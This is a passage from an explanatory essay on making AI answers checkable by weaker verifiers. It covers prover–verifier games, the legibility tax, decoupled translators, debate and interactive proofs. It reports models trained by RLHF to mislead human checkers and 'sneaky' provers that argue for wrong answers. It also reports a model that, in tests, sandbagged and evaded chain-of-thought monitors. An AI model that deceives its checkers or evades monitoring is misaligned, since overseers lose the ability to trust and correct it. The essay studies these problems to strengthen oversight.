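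A more obvious way to make solutions easier for people to check would be to have people rate them and train the model to earn high ratings. Companies commonly train chatbots this way, using what is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But a model can earn a high rating with an answer that only looks right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models that are now old. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the right one of two answers to a question about a long text. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. Training used substitutes for these people's verdicts. For the reading task, the reward came from another model that imitated human judgements. For programming, it came from passing the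 two simplest tests, because the students mostly wrote simple tests.

After training, people accepted many more wrong answers, although the models had barely become more accurate:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
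| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained programs were also harder to read. In one case, a wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to see.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on true correctness instead, and these models misled people much less. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so people often chose "unsure". On the programming task, people became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. The reading result resembles what Kirchner and colleagues saw when they rewarded only correctness, but the programming result suggests that this doesn't always make a model's work harder to judge.

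These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading model had seen only the beginning of each text, which in about 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the right answer. The model that gave rewards never saw the text, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of a realistic design.

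Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text in one of the two reading set-ups and also used a newer model. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the problem disappeared. They didn't repeat the study with people, and they agree that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original results still show that people often accept wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

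Checkability training removes part of this incentive because the verifier learns from known answers rather than people's opinions. But it can't remove people's weaknesses, which a prover could still exploit by accident.

### Persuasion without checking

More recent models can be very persuasive even without special training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for political positions in written conversations. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In a separate experiment, an AI system asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. It raised about 21 pence more per person than an unrelated chat did, while professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more than the unrelated chat.

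The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. An AI system typically made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also hardly noticed inaccuracy, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

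This troubling result suggests that more explanation does not automatically protect the reader. A longer solution gives a careful checker more to examine, but it also gives a less careful one more reasons to feel convinced. In checkability training, extra claims carry a risk because a false step is supposed to lower the verifier's score. There is no such penalty when human readers don't check the claims.

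The comparison has limits. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants gave opinions on political questions, which mostly have no right answer, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors knew that a solution might be wrong and had a single problem to check. The persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That is less reassuring when someone has to approve code, because the code may be running long before the effect wears off.

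## How much accuracy does legibility cost, and can the cost be avoided?

By the end of checkability training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. But the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to get right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The idea of a "legibility tax" goes back to Jan Leike, who later co-wrote a paper on prover–verifier games. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), he used "alignment tax" for the worse performance, extra development work or later release that can result from making an AI system do what people intend. Losing accuracy to gain legibility is a tax on performance, although Leike's post doesn't use the phrase "legibility tax".

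Leike suggested two ways to measure a loss of performance. One is the drop in the model's score. The other is the extra computation that the aligned model needs to get back to the old score. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, it uses twice as much computation, which is a tax of 100%. (He also gives the example of writing four answers to one question in ten, and calls this a 40% tax. It should be 30%, because the first of the four answers isn't extra.)

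He argued that even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another model. For AI systems that do alignment research, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could sometimes be acceptable, since they don't compete for customers in the same way. How much accuracy people will give up for legibility also depends on the use. A company selling a homework helper would lose customers if its model made twice as many mistakes. But an engineer who may approve only checked code gains nothing from a more accurate model if nobody can follow its code.

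### Why solutions drift when only the answer counts

Correctness-only training rewards the prover whenever its final answer is right. The rest of the solution affects the reward only by making a right answer more or less likely. A clear solution to the problem about Shawna's father and a page of false starts earn the same reward if both end in 45. If the false starts make the prover right slightly more often, training will favour them.

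Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only prover took to solving each problem in several ways, probably because a prover that gets 45 by one method and 36 by another has a chance to notice its mistake. But a reader then has to check several arguments and work out which of them support the answer. The reward didn't discourage long solutions until they reached the maximum length allowed. This happened after about 8,000 training steps and made accuracy drop sharply, presumably because many solutions were cut off before the final answer.

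*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, reports a similar drift on harder problems. An experimental model, R1-Zero, earned rewards for right answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers, but not for what the reasoning looked like. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chain of thought was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

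For the next model, R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. This reward made the model perform slightly worse, but the company kept it because the text was more readable. R1 therefore had a small legibility tax too, although the reward is a crude measure of legibility, since muddled English can score as high as a clear explanation.

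DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training, and because retraining the judge takes a lot of computation. Checkability training requires that extra computation, since it trains a new verifier in every round. In Leike's terms, this is a development tax, which would come on top of any loss of accuracy.

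### What the 2024 prover lost

Kirchner and colleagues show their provers' accuracies in charts. Kim and Lee put them at about 60% for the prover trained with the game and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. OpenAI's summary of the same result says the game achieved half the improvement that correctness-only training did. These figures are consistent if the starting model solved about 40% of the problems, since 60% is halfway from 40% to 80%.

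How large this tax is depends on how it is measured. The prover fails on 40 problems in 100 instead of 20, twice as many, but extra attempts might recover much of the loss. Suppose the prover has a 60% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and the verifier always recognises a right solution. With two attempts, the prover would solve 84%, so doubling the computation would more than make up for the tax. The real gain would be smaller, because the prover would fail some problems on every attempt and the verifier makes mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues didn't measure the tax in this way, although their training produces the verifier that would choose between the attempts.

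The researchers think their comparison may overstate how much accuracy is lost by making answers legible, mainly because the helpful prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution. People who solve a hard problem usually try things out on scrap paper and then write a clean copy. The helpful prover had to submit its rough work, so the verifier would mark it down for false starts and half-formed ideas, even if these would have helped the prover find the answer.

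Part of the accuracy loss may also come from the training setup rather than from legibility. Sharing weights with the sneaky prover may have made the helpful prover less accurate towards the end of each round. The researchers tuned few of the training settings, and the helpful prover was still improving in later rounds. With separate models and better settings, the same game might have produced a more accurate prover.

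Kirchner and colleagues add that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more legible, but they didn't know of a principled way to choose when. Using that earlier prover as the baseline would make the tax look smaller, but it would also test the game harder. If the correctness-only prover was as legible as the game-trained one when its accuracy passed 60%, the researchers could have had the same result by stopping there, without a verifier or a sneaky prover.

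Legibility could also reduce accuracy more on other problems. GSM8K problems are fairly easy and have standard solutions, so the usual way to solve one is also an easy way to explain it. A model working on a research problem may first have to try many approaches that fail. If a small verifier had to be able to follow all of that work, the model might lose much more accuracy than the prover did on school arithmetic.

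### Solving first and translating afterwards

If the trouble comes from using one text for two purposes, a natural remedy is to have two texts. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn a chain of thought into a well-written proof. Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026 and called it a decoupled prover–verifier game. It has three parts:

- The solver learns only to get right answers. The researchers then freeze it.
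- The translator rewrites the solver's solution. In the faithful role, it should keep the solver's answer and make a convincing case for it. In the sneaky role, it should make a convincing case for a wrong answer.
- The verifier reads the problem and the rewritten solution, but not the original one, and estimates whether the answer is right.

The researchers give the sneaky translator the right answer so that it can reliably avoid that answer without solving the problem itself. As in checkability training, they alternate between training the verifier and the translator, starting from fresh copies each round. The verifier's training material includes solutions from all earlier rounds, with each round counting twice as much as the one before, so the latest makes up slightly more than half.

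A translator that has to keep the solver's answers can't be right on every problem unless the solver is. This is why Kim and Lee needed a definition of completeness that covers only right answers. Write s for the solver's solution to a problem x, and τ(s) for the faithful translator's version of it. As before, v is the verifier's score, and correct(x, z) is 1 if the solution z ends in the right answer. The three conditions are:

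- Faithfulness: for every x, τ(s) ends in the same answer as s.
- Completeness: for every x, if correct(x, τ(s)) = 1, then v(x, τ(s)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every possible text z, if correct(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0.

Kim and Lee's definition of soundness requires the verifier to reject every possible wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues' definition is less strict because it covers only provers from one family of models.

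The losses and rewards have the same form as in the 2024 game, except that the faithful translator fits its role when its answer matches the solver's, even if that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee prove that a verifier and a faithful translator meet all three conditions exactly when they form a verifier-leading equilibrium with some sneaky translator.

Much of the proof follows the 2024 one, but the part about faithfulness is new. Under the rules, a solution that fits its role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing the latter is. A translator that changed one of the solver's answers could therefore earn more by changing it back.

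This is true even when the solver is wrong. The faithful translator then has to argue for a wrong answer, and a sound verifier rejects its argument. The translator gets r(0, 1), the reward for an unconvincing solution that fits the role, which is low but higher than anything it could get by correcting the mistake. The theorem thus describes a translator that never improves on the solver. Like the 2024 theorem, it assumes a perfect verifier is available, and it doesn't require the translation to contain any reasoning.

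### When the solver is wrong

The rewards in the theorem encourage the faithful translator to make wrong answers convincing, and a translator that did so would be worse than none. It gets a higher reward for a more convincing solution, whether or not the solver was right. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that when the solver is wrong, the faithful and sneaky translators are both trying to trick the verifier. This does no harm at the equilibrium, because the verifier can't be tricked there, but a verifier that is still being trained can be.

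In their experiments, Kim and Lee used a different reward. The translator writes four versions of each of the solver's solutions, and the verifier gives each version a score, which can be negative or positive. Kim and Lee rescale the four scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the faithful role, a version receives the flat penalty of −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if its score is no higher than average. Any other version receives its rescaled score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

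Suppose that all four versions keep the solver's answer and have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1:

| Verifier's score | Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The change of sign seems intended to stop the translator from making wrong answers convincing, but it only partly succeeds. When the solver is wrong, the most convincing version earns less than the second most convincing, but the two least convincing versions earn the lowest reward, even though they are the least likely to mislead anyone.

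This holds for any scores, because none of four numbers rescaled in this way can be higher than about 1.73. An above-average version therefore never earns less than −1.73, even if the solver was wrong, while every other version earns −2. The training algorithm compares the versions with one another, so it pushes the translator to be slightly more convincing than its own average when the answer is wrong. Training doesn't encourage the translator to correct the answer, because that also earns −2.

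Dropping the flat penalty for unconvincing versions of wrong solutions would remove this problem. When the solution is wrong, the faithful translator would then get the most reward for the least convincing version. But it doesn't receive the right answer, so it could respond to this incentive only if it detected from the solution that something was wrong.

### Almost no loss of accuracy

Kim and Lee used small models that were already old in 2026. The solver and translator started as Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, and the verifier started as Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many. They trained the models on 16,000 GSM8K-style problems, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translator, and tested them on another 1,024.

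| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by the faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing it on about two of the 1,024 problems. The difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is a single problem, so by this measure the legibility tax has practically disappeared.

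The faithful translator is given the solver's final answer and told to finish with it. A program that copied the answer and wrote nothing else would have an accuracy of 57.0%, so keeping the accuracy was easy and the result is less impressive than it looks. Making the solutions easier to check is harder, and Kim and Lee have little evidence that they did. They had no human judges, and they don't report how often the verifier accepted wrong solutions, which matters a great deal when the solver is wrong on 43% of the problems.

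Kim and Lee publish translations of one solution, to a problem about library books. The faithful translator explained the solution in five wordy steps before training and in only two after eight rounds. Kim and Lee describe the later version as much shorter and straight to the point. But its two steps show only that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today. It then gives the answer, 168, without showing the addition.

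The solver's original solution included this addition, 42 + 126 = 168, but the translator removed it, even though it is the step a reader most needs to see. The translation is now almost the same as the sneaky translator's solution from the same round, which gives the same two steps and then the answer 126. A reader can tell which one is right only by going back to the question and doing the last step. One example can't show how common this is, but it is the only one they published, and it counts against the claim that the translations are easier to check.

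The translator may leave out steps partly because of the verifier. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters can probably add 42 and 126, so the translator would lose nothing by leaving the addition out. In the 2024 experiments, training with a verifier as large as the prover also failed to make solutions legible. Kim and Lee briefly tried a verifier a third of the size, but saw only limited improvement in legibility.

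### Was the comparison fair?

The single prover's 22.3% is a poor result even for the ordinary game. Its accuracy rose by 12.7 percentage points, about 27% of the 47.4-point gain from training the solver for correctness. OpenAI's prover achieved half of the gain from correctness training. Some of the difference probably comes from how Kim and Lee set up their version rather than from the game itself.

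The most likely cause, which they point out themselves, is that the single prover has to write its proof without any rough work hidden from the verifier. The solver can write up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of rough work before the translator writes up to 2,048 more. They suggest that the lack of hidden rough work may have been another main cause of the legibility tax, alongside the demand that one model be both correct and checkable. They also stopped training the single prover in its fourth round, while the translator had eight.

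A fairer comparison would let the single prover write rough work first and show the verifier only the proof that follows. If its accuracy then rose to about 57%, the benefit would come from separating the rough work from the proof, and a second model would be unnecessary. Kim and Lee leave this experiment to future work. A separate translator would still have a practical advantage, because developers could add it to an already trained solver without retraining the solver.

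The two-text method also takes more computation, which accuracy figures don't measure. The decoupled system has to run the solver and then the translator, which reads the solver's work before writing its own. If the translation is as long as the original, the system has to write roughly twice as much text, which is a tax of about 100% by Leike's second measure. Shorter translations reduce this tax. Many users would accept it for important questions, and they could skip the translation when they don't intend to check the answer.

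### Checkable answers and readable reasoning

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the solver's solution. Their instructions also tell the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward checks only the answer. If the solver factors 8,051 by trying every prime in turn and the translator derives the factors from 90² − 7², the proof is valid but doesn't show how the solver found them.

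This matters to somebody who wants to know what the solver was trying to do, but not to somebody who only wants to know whether 8,051 is composite. For example, a solver might write in its chain of thought that it will leave a security hole in a program because nobody is likely to look there. Rewarding a translator for being convincing encourages it to omit that sentence, and a reader would then have to check the original chain of thought to find it.

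In one respect, translation makes the original solution more trustworthy. Kirchner and colleagues worry that a model could learn to hide its intentions if its chain of thought has to convince a verifier. In the decoupled game, only the translation has to convince the verifier, so training doesn't reward the solver for making its reasoning look innocent. But training doesn't reward it for keeping its reasoning readable either, and training for correctness alone made the 2024 prover's solutions unintelligible. Developers might therefore get answers that are easier to check but reasoning that is harder to monitor.

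There is some evidence that more accurate models tend to write reasoning that is less useful to weaker ones. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* gave weaker models the beginnings of 12 open models' chains of thought and found a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helped. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81%, ranked second to last for how much its reasoning helped, while OpenReasoning-32B ranked second with 58% accuracy.

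This correlation is weak and has clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were both about 70% accurate, near the top, and came first and third for helping weaker models. Both wrote long chains of thought, and the positive correlation between length and helpfulness (0.68) was stronger than the negative one between accuracy and helpfulness. The two models may thus have needed more computation to be legible, but not given up accuracy. The comparison also doesn't measure the legibility tax, because different companies trained the models in different ways. Measuring the tax requires training the same model with and without pressure to be legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* leaves open whether the trade-off is inevitable or exists only because developers haven't trained their models for legibility.

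Reasoning that helps a weaker model also seems to be easier for it to check, at least in mathematics. The same researchers asked small models to judge whether chains of thought were correct, and scored them from 0 to 1 on how many of the wrong chains they caught and how many of the chains they flagged were actually wrong. When the mistakes arose naturally, the small models scored about 0.80 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning and 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's, but only 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. When the researchers planted the mistakes, which makes the comparison fairer, the gap was much smaller (0.93 and 0.90 against 0.83). On graduate-level science questions, where clear steps are little help to a judge who doesn't know the facts, the reasoning's helpfulness to weaker models no longer predicted the judges' success once the researchers had allowed for length.

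### Readable reasoning may not be the real reasoning

Translation would lose less if the original chain of thought was never a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can tell from the text which steps mattered. They cut off a chain of thought before and after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. If including a step raises that share from 50% to 90%, for example, the step was important.

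In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps that look almost alike had different effects on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The first, which suggested that the model might have made an error in setting up the problem, did not change that chance. The second, which suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of one point, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

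Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the best result possible with the measurements. Training a model specially for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but when the answer was right, even that model missed most of the important steps. This is unfortunate because somebody trying to learn how a model succeeds would study the steps in its correct solutions.

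The model had often found its answer before it wrote out the steps. Du and colleagues counted the responses from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in which a right answer was more likely than not from the first step to the end. These made up 24% of responses without the model's "thinking" mode and 61% with it. They conclude that thinking helps mostly because the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it starts to write. They studied only small models, mainly on mathematics and mainly without the thinking mode, so larger models could behave differently.

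When the original chain of thought doesn't record how the model found the answer, a translator's proof may be almost as honest, even though it doesn't record this either. But the original can still be useful for monitoring, because even an incomplete account of the model's reasoning can reveal that the model is planning something it shouldn't.

Developers do rely on it in this way, and their latest models may be making it less dependable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and states in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

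These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. They show that a chain of thought can be clear and still leave out what an overseer needs to know, a problem that legibility training doesn't address. The findings are not evidence that Astra's reasoning has become unintelligible, and OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The company also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules overall.

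Another worry is that models may stop writing down their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which the same layers process the text repeatedly, so that the model can do more computation before it writes each word. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until no human could follow the models' reasoning. They said the design didn't necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

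Such a change would also affect the decoupled game. Kim and Lee's translator starts from a written solution, which in their example it mostly had to shorten. If the solver wrote only its answer, the translator would have to find the whole argument itself. On a hard problem, it would need to be almost as capable as the solver.

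## What changes when the verifier can ask questions or hear several provers?

In checkability training, the prover sends one solution and the verifier can't ask about it. Some claims are much easier to check in a conversation. One example is the claim that two graphs (networks of dots joined by lines) are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of one graph's dots turns it into the other. If two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can show it in one message by listing which dot matches which, so the verifier can compare the lines. But nobody knows a short one-message proof that works for every pair of graphs that are *not* isomorphic.

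A conversation solves the problem. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ in more than their labels, a sufficiently powerful prover can compare the shuffled graph with both originals and always answer correctly. If they differ only in their labels, shuffled copies of the two look alike, so the prover can only guess. A cheating prover passes ten rounds, each with a new toss and a new shuffle, with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

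As in the 1985 proof about squares, the verifier never has to solve the problem itself. It must keep its coin tosses secret, because a prover that saw them could pass every round even if the graphs were identical.

### From one message to a conversation

Hammond and Adam-Day generalised the 2021 game to include conversations like this. Their game can have any number of provers and verifiers, who write to each other in channels. A fixed rule determines who may write in which channel and when, and players see only the channels they belong to. Play ends when one of the verifiers answers "yes" or "no", and this verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. The verifiers can't solve the problem without help, but any prover could, and the two sides' interests conflict at least partly.

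The 2021 theorem requires a verifier that never accepts a false claim. Such a verifier gains nothing fundamental from conversation, because any claim it can check already has a short one-message proof. The verifier in the graph example can do more because it tolerates a 1/1,024 chance of accepting a false claim.

But Hammond and Adam-Day argue that once the one-message game allows errors, a valid protocol (one whose completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1) may no longer be an equilibrium, and an equilibrium may no longer be valid.

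The first failure is fairly harmless. In their example, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability 3/8 after one message and 5/8 after another. Both are within the permitted error, so the protocol is valid whichever message the prover sends. But a prover that sends the less convincing message can gain by switching to the other, so the prover and verifier aren't in equilibrium.

The second, more serious failure comes from measuring the verifier's average loss. Suppose, ignoring the prover's messages, that there are only three claims. Claim A is false and makes up 80% of the questions. Claim B is false, claim C is true, and each makes up 10%. The verifier can choose at random among three rules: reject only A, reject only B, or reject everything.

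| Verifier's strategy | Accepts A (false) | Accepts B (false) | Accepts C (true) | Average loss | Sum of worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half "reject only A", half "reject only B" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Half "reject only A", half "reject everything" | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.14 | 1 |

The first strategy is valid. The second isn't, because it treats B and C exactly alike although one is false and the other true. But it has the lowest average logarithmic loss of any mixture, since it is always right about the common claim. (The counterexample that Hammond and Adam-Day print for this half seems not to work as written, because its prover could do better by sending a different message on one of the questions. The trouble with average losses doesn't depend on it.)

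Their solution is to score both players on the worst case. Let e₁ be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and e₀ its highest error rate on any false one. The losses are then:

verifier's loss = e₁ + e₀

prover's loss = e₁ − e₀

The verifier now prefers the first strategy in the table, whose loss is 0.5, to the second, whose loss is 1. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, if a problem has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier with these losses and several rounds of messages form one exactly when they are at an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium.

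The theorem's use of "approximate" is loose enough to include any protocol whose error rates add up to less than 1, even one where they add up to 0.99. A small margin can still be useful if the verifier can repeat the conversation. Suppose it accepts true claims 60% of the time and false ones at most 50% of the time. In 1,000 repetitions, a true claim would be accepted about 600 times and a false one at most about 500, so a cut-off at 550 would rarely give the wrong verdict.

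### Why this equilibrium is hard to reach

The theorem replaces the problem of finding a proof system with that of finding an equilibrium, which isn't easy either. One difficulty is that the question on which the verifier does worst may not be in its training set.

Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary, a third player that picks the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier is most likely to fail. They prove that the equilibria of the new game correspond to those of the original. But the adversary must be able to produce any possible claim. If the claims are that computer programs are correct, those would include a claim about a program with the one bug that the verifier always misses, and somebody would have to know that the program was wrong.

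The other difficulty is that the verifier has to commit to its rule first, so its updates should account for how the prover will respond to each change. Researchers can approximate this by updating the prover faster than the verifier and adding a correction to the verifier's updates. Computing the exact correction requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the prover, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a prover with seven billion weights.

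A method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) requires less computation because it replaces the inverse with a single number, the prover's learning rate, but training may then never settle. In theory, blending LOLA with another method makes training settle near stable points. Hammond and Adam-Day used none of these more advanced methods in their experiments. When they presented the work in 2025, they concluded that training algorithms still needed much improvement.

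### What each protocol could check in principle

Complexity theorists have worked out which claims an ideal verifier could check under each set of rules. Hammond and Adam-Day use these results to compare the protocols.

| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Claims an ideal verifier could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 game | One | One | NP: claims with short proofs that a computer can check quickly |
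| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Two, opposed | One | MA: like NP, but the verifier may toss coins and make occasional errors |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Several | PSPACE: claims a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | Two, on the same side | Several | NEXP: claims whose proofs may be exponentially long |

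These limits assume provers with unlimited computing power and a verifier that follows the best possible rule without mistakes, so they don't describe what trained networks can do. Letting a small language model question two provers doesn't enable it to check exponentially long proofs. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the debate result that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research on supervision should focus on what models can learn.

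**A second prover on the same side** helps because the verifier can question the two separately, as a detective would question two suspects. The provers may agree on a story beforehand, but neither knows what the other is asked. Suppose they claim to have coloured an enormous map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The verifier asks one prover for the colours of two neighbouring countries and the other for the colour of one of them. A single prover without a valid colouring could invent two different colours every time. With two provers, the answers will sometimes disagree, because the second doesn't know which neighbour the first was also asked about. The verifier can repeat this with other countries without reading the whole map.

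**Zero-knowledge proofs** convince the verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. The graph conversation has this property if the verifier follows the rules, because the verifier already knows the right answer to every question it asks. But a dishonest verifier could send a third graph without knowing which of the original two it matches, and learn that from the reply.

To prevent such leaks, Hammond and Adam-Day add two more verifiers to the game. One tries to extract information from the prover, and the other, the simulator, tries to produce the same conversation without the prover's help. If the simulator succeeds, the conversation contained nothing that a verifier couldn't have written alone. Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind could be used to stop people from copying a model by asking it questions, but they would be close to the opposite of legible proofs for someone who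 wants to understand an answer.

### Two tests with trained networks

Hammond and Adam-Day first trained small networks to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic, using 10,000 graphs with about ten nodes each. A standard test labels each node according to its neighbours' labels and repeats this until differences between the graphs show up. The kind of network they used can do only one repetition per layer. By choosing pairs that needed a certain number of repetitions, the researchers could put a known limit on how well the verifier could do alone.

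With one prover and several messages, the verifier became almost perfect at recognising valid claims. The one-message game, debate and the multi-prover version brought no improvement. The researchers attribute this mainly to the task. The verifier can use a simple strategy, which is to pick a random dot in one graph and ask the prover for the matching dot in the other. This strategy is impossible if the verifier can't ask questions, and it is harder to learn with several provers.

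They also varied the verifier's size. Conversation helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the problem alone but strong enough to learn how to question the prover. In the zero-knowledge version, they varied how strongly training penalised the prover for leaking information. Leakage tended to fall as the penalty rose, though the trend was rough.

In the second test, which was closer to a real use, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program matched a written description. For each problem, the researchers took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one. They then checked that the altered program still ran as valid Python but failed at least one test. The typical bug changed only seven characters. The provers were GPT-4o and the verifiers were GPT-4o-mini, both 2024 models.

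The researchers trained the models in eight rounds. In each round, they kept the conversations in which the verifier had judged correctly and trained fresh copies of the models on everything kept so far. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The neural interactive proof and its multi-prover version had the largest gains, at around 11%.

The ranking changed when the researchers looked at programs the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, with the multi-prover version doing best. But they had also noticed that debate and the lone verifier began by accepting too few programs, and that training only on their correct verdicts made this worse. In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the right answers. This reduced persistent mistakes under every protocol, and debate now did particularly well.

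The correction also made the lone verifier much more accurate, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little. Much of the original 11% advantage may therefore have come from training the lone verifier badly. The experiment is better evidence that conversation can reduce persistent mistakes than that it makes the average verdict much more accurate. It also provides little evidence about the difference between NP and PSPACE, since the verifier in both kinds of protocol was the same small model reading short programs.

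### Two provers on opposite sides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and each tries to convince a judge, who may be a person. They hoped the judge wouldn't have to find the mistake in a wrong argument, because the opposing system has an incentive to point it out.

This can save the judge a lot of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method called cross-examination. Suppose an answer comes from a calculation with about a million simple steps (2²⁰), each of which combines two bits into one. The first debater writes down the result of every step, and the second debater names one step and says it is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that step, then three more to check its result against its two inputs. If the first debater was honest, every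 step is correct and the objection fails, but if the final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong. The judge can therefore settle the dispute by reading 23 bits instead of the full record of about a million.

Debate also has an advantage over the neural interactive proof that the table doesn't show, which is that it works better with human judgement. Both reach PSPACE, but the result for the neural interactive proof, which has a single prover, relies on turning the whole computation into a mathematical formula. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that this doesn't work when the computation has to consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. A person who decides whether a contract clause is fair is an oracle, and so is the web. The debate result still holds with an oracle, because the debaters can narrow their dispute to a question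 that the judge can ask the oracle.

Debate relies on assumptions about the debaters. Chen and colleagues list three: the two systems must have the right incentives to argue, they must be equally capable, and one of them must be telling the truth. The third assumption depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may be true for some questions and not others.

Merlin–Arthur classifiers also use two opposed provers, but the verifier hears only one of them. In Hammond and Adam-Day's definition, a coin toss decides whether a helpful or an unhelpful prover shows the verifier a feature of the input, such as part of an image. The verifier isn't told which prover chose the feature, and either names a class or answers "not sure". It succeeds if it names the right class or, when the prover is unhelpful, if it answers "not sure". This game is closer to checkability training, with its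 helpful and sneaky roles, than to debate. The main difference from checkability training is that the verifier may abstain when the evidence could be a trick.

### When nobody can find the mistake

Cross-examination works only if the second debater can find the wrong step. In *recursive* debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller ones and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this, without writing everything down, until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into hard ones.

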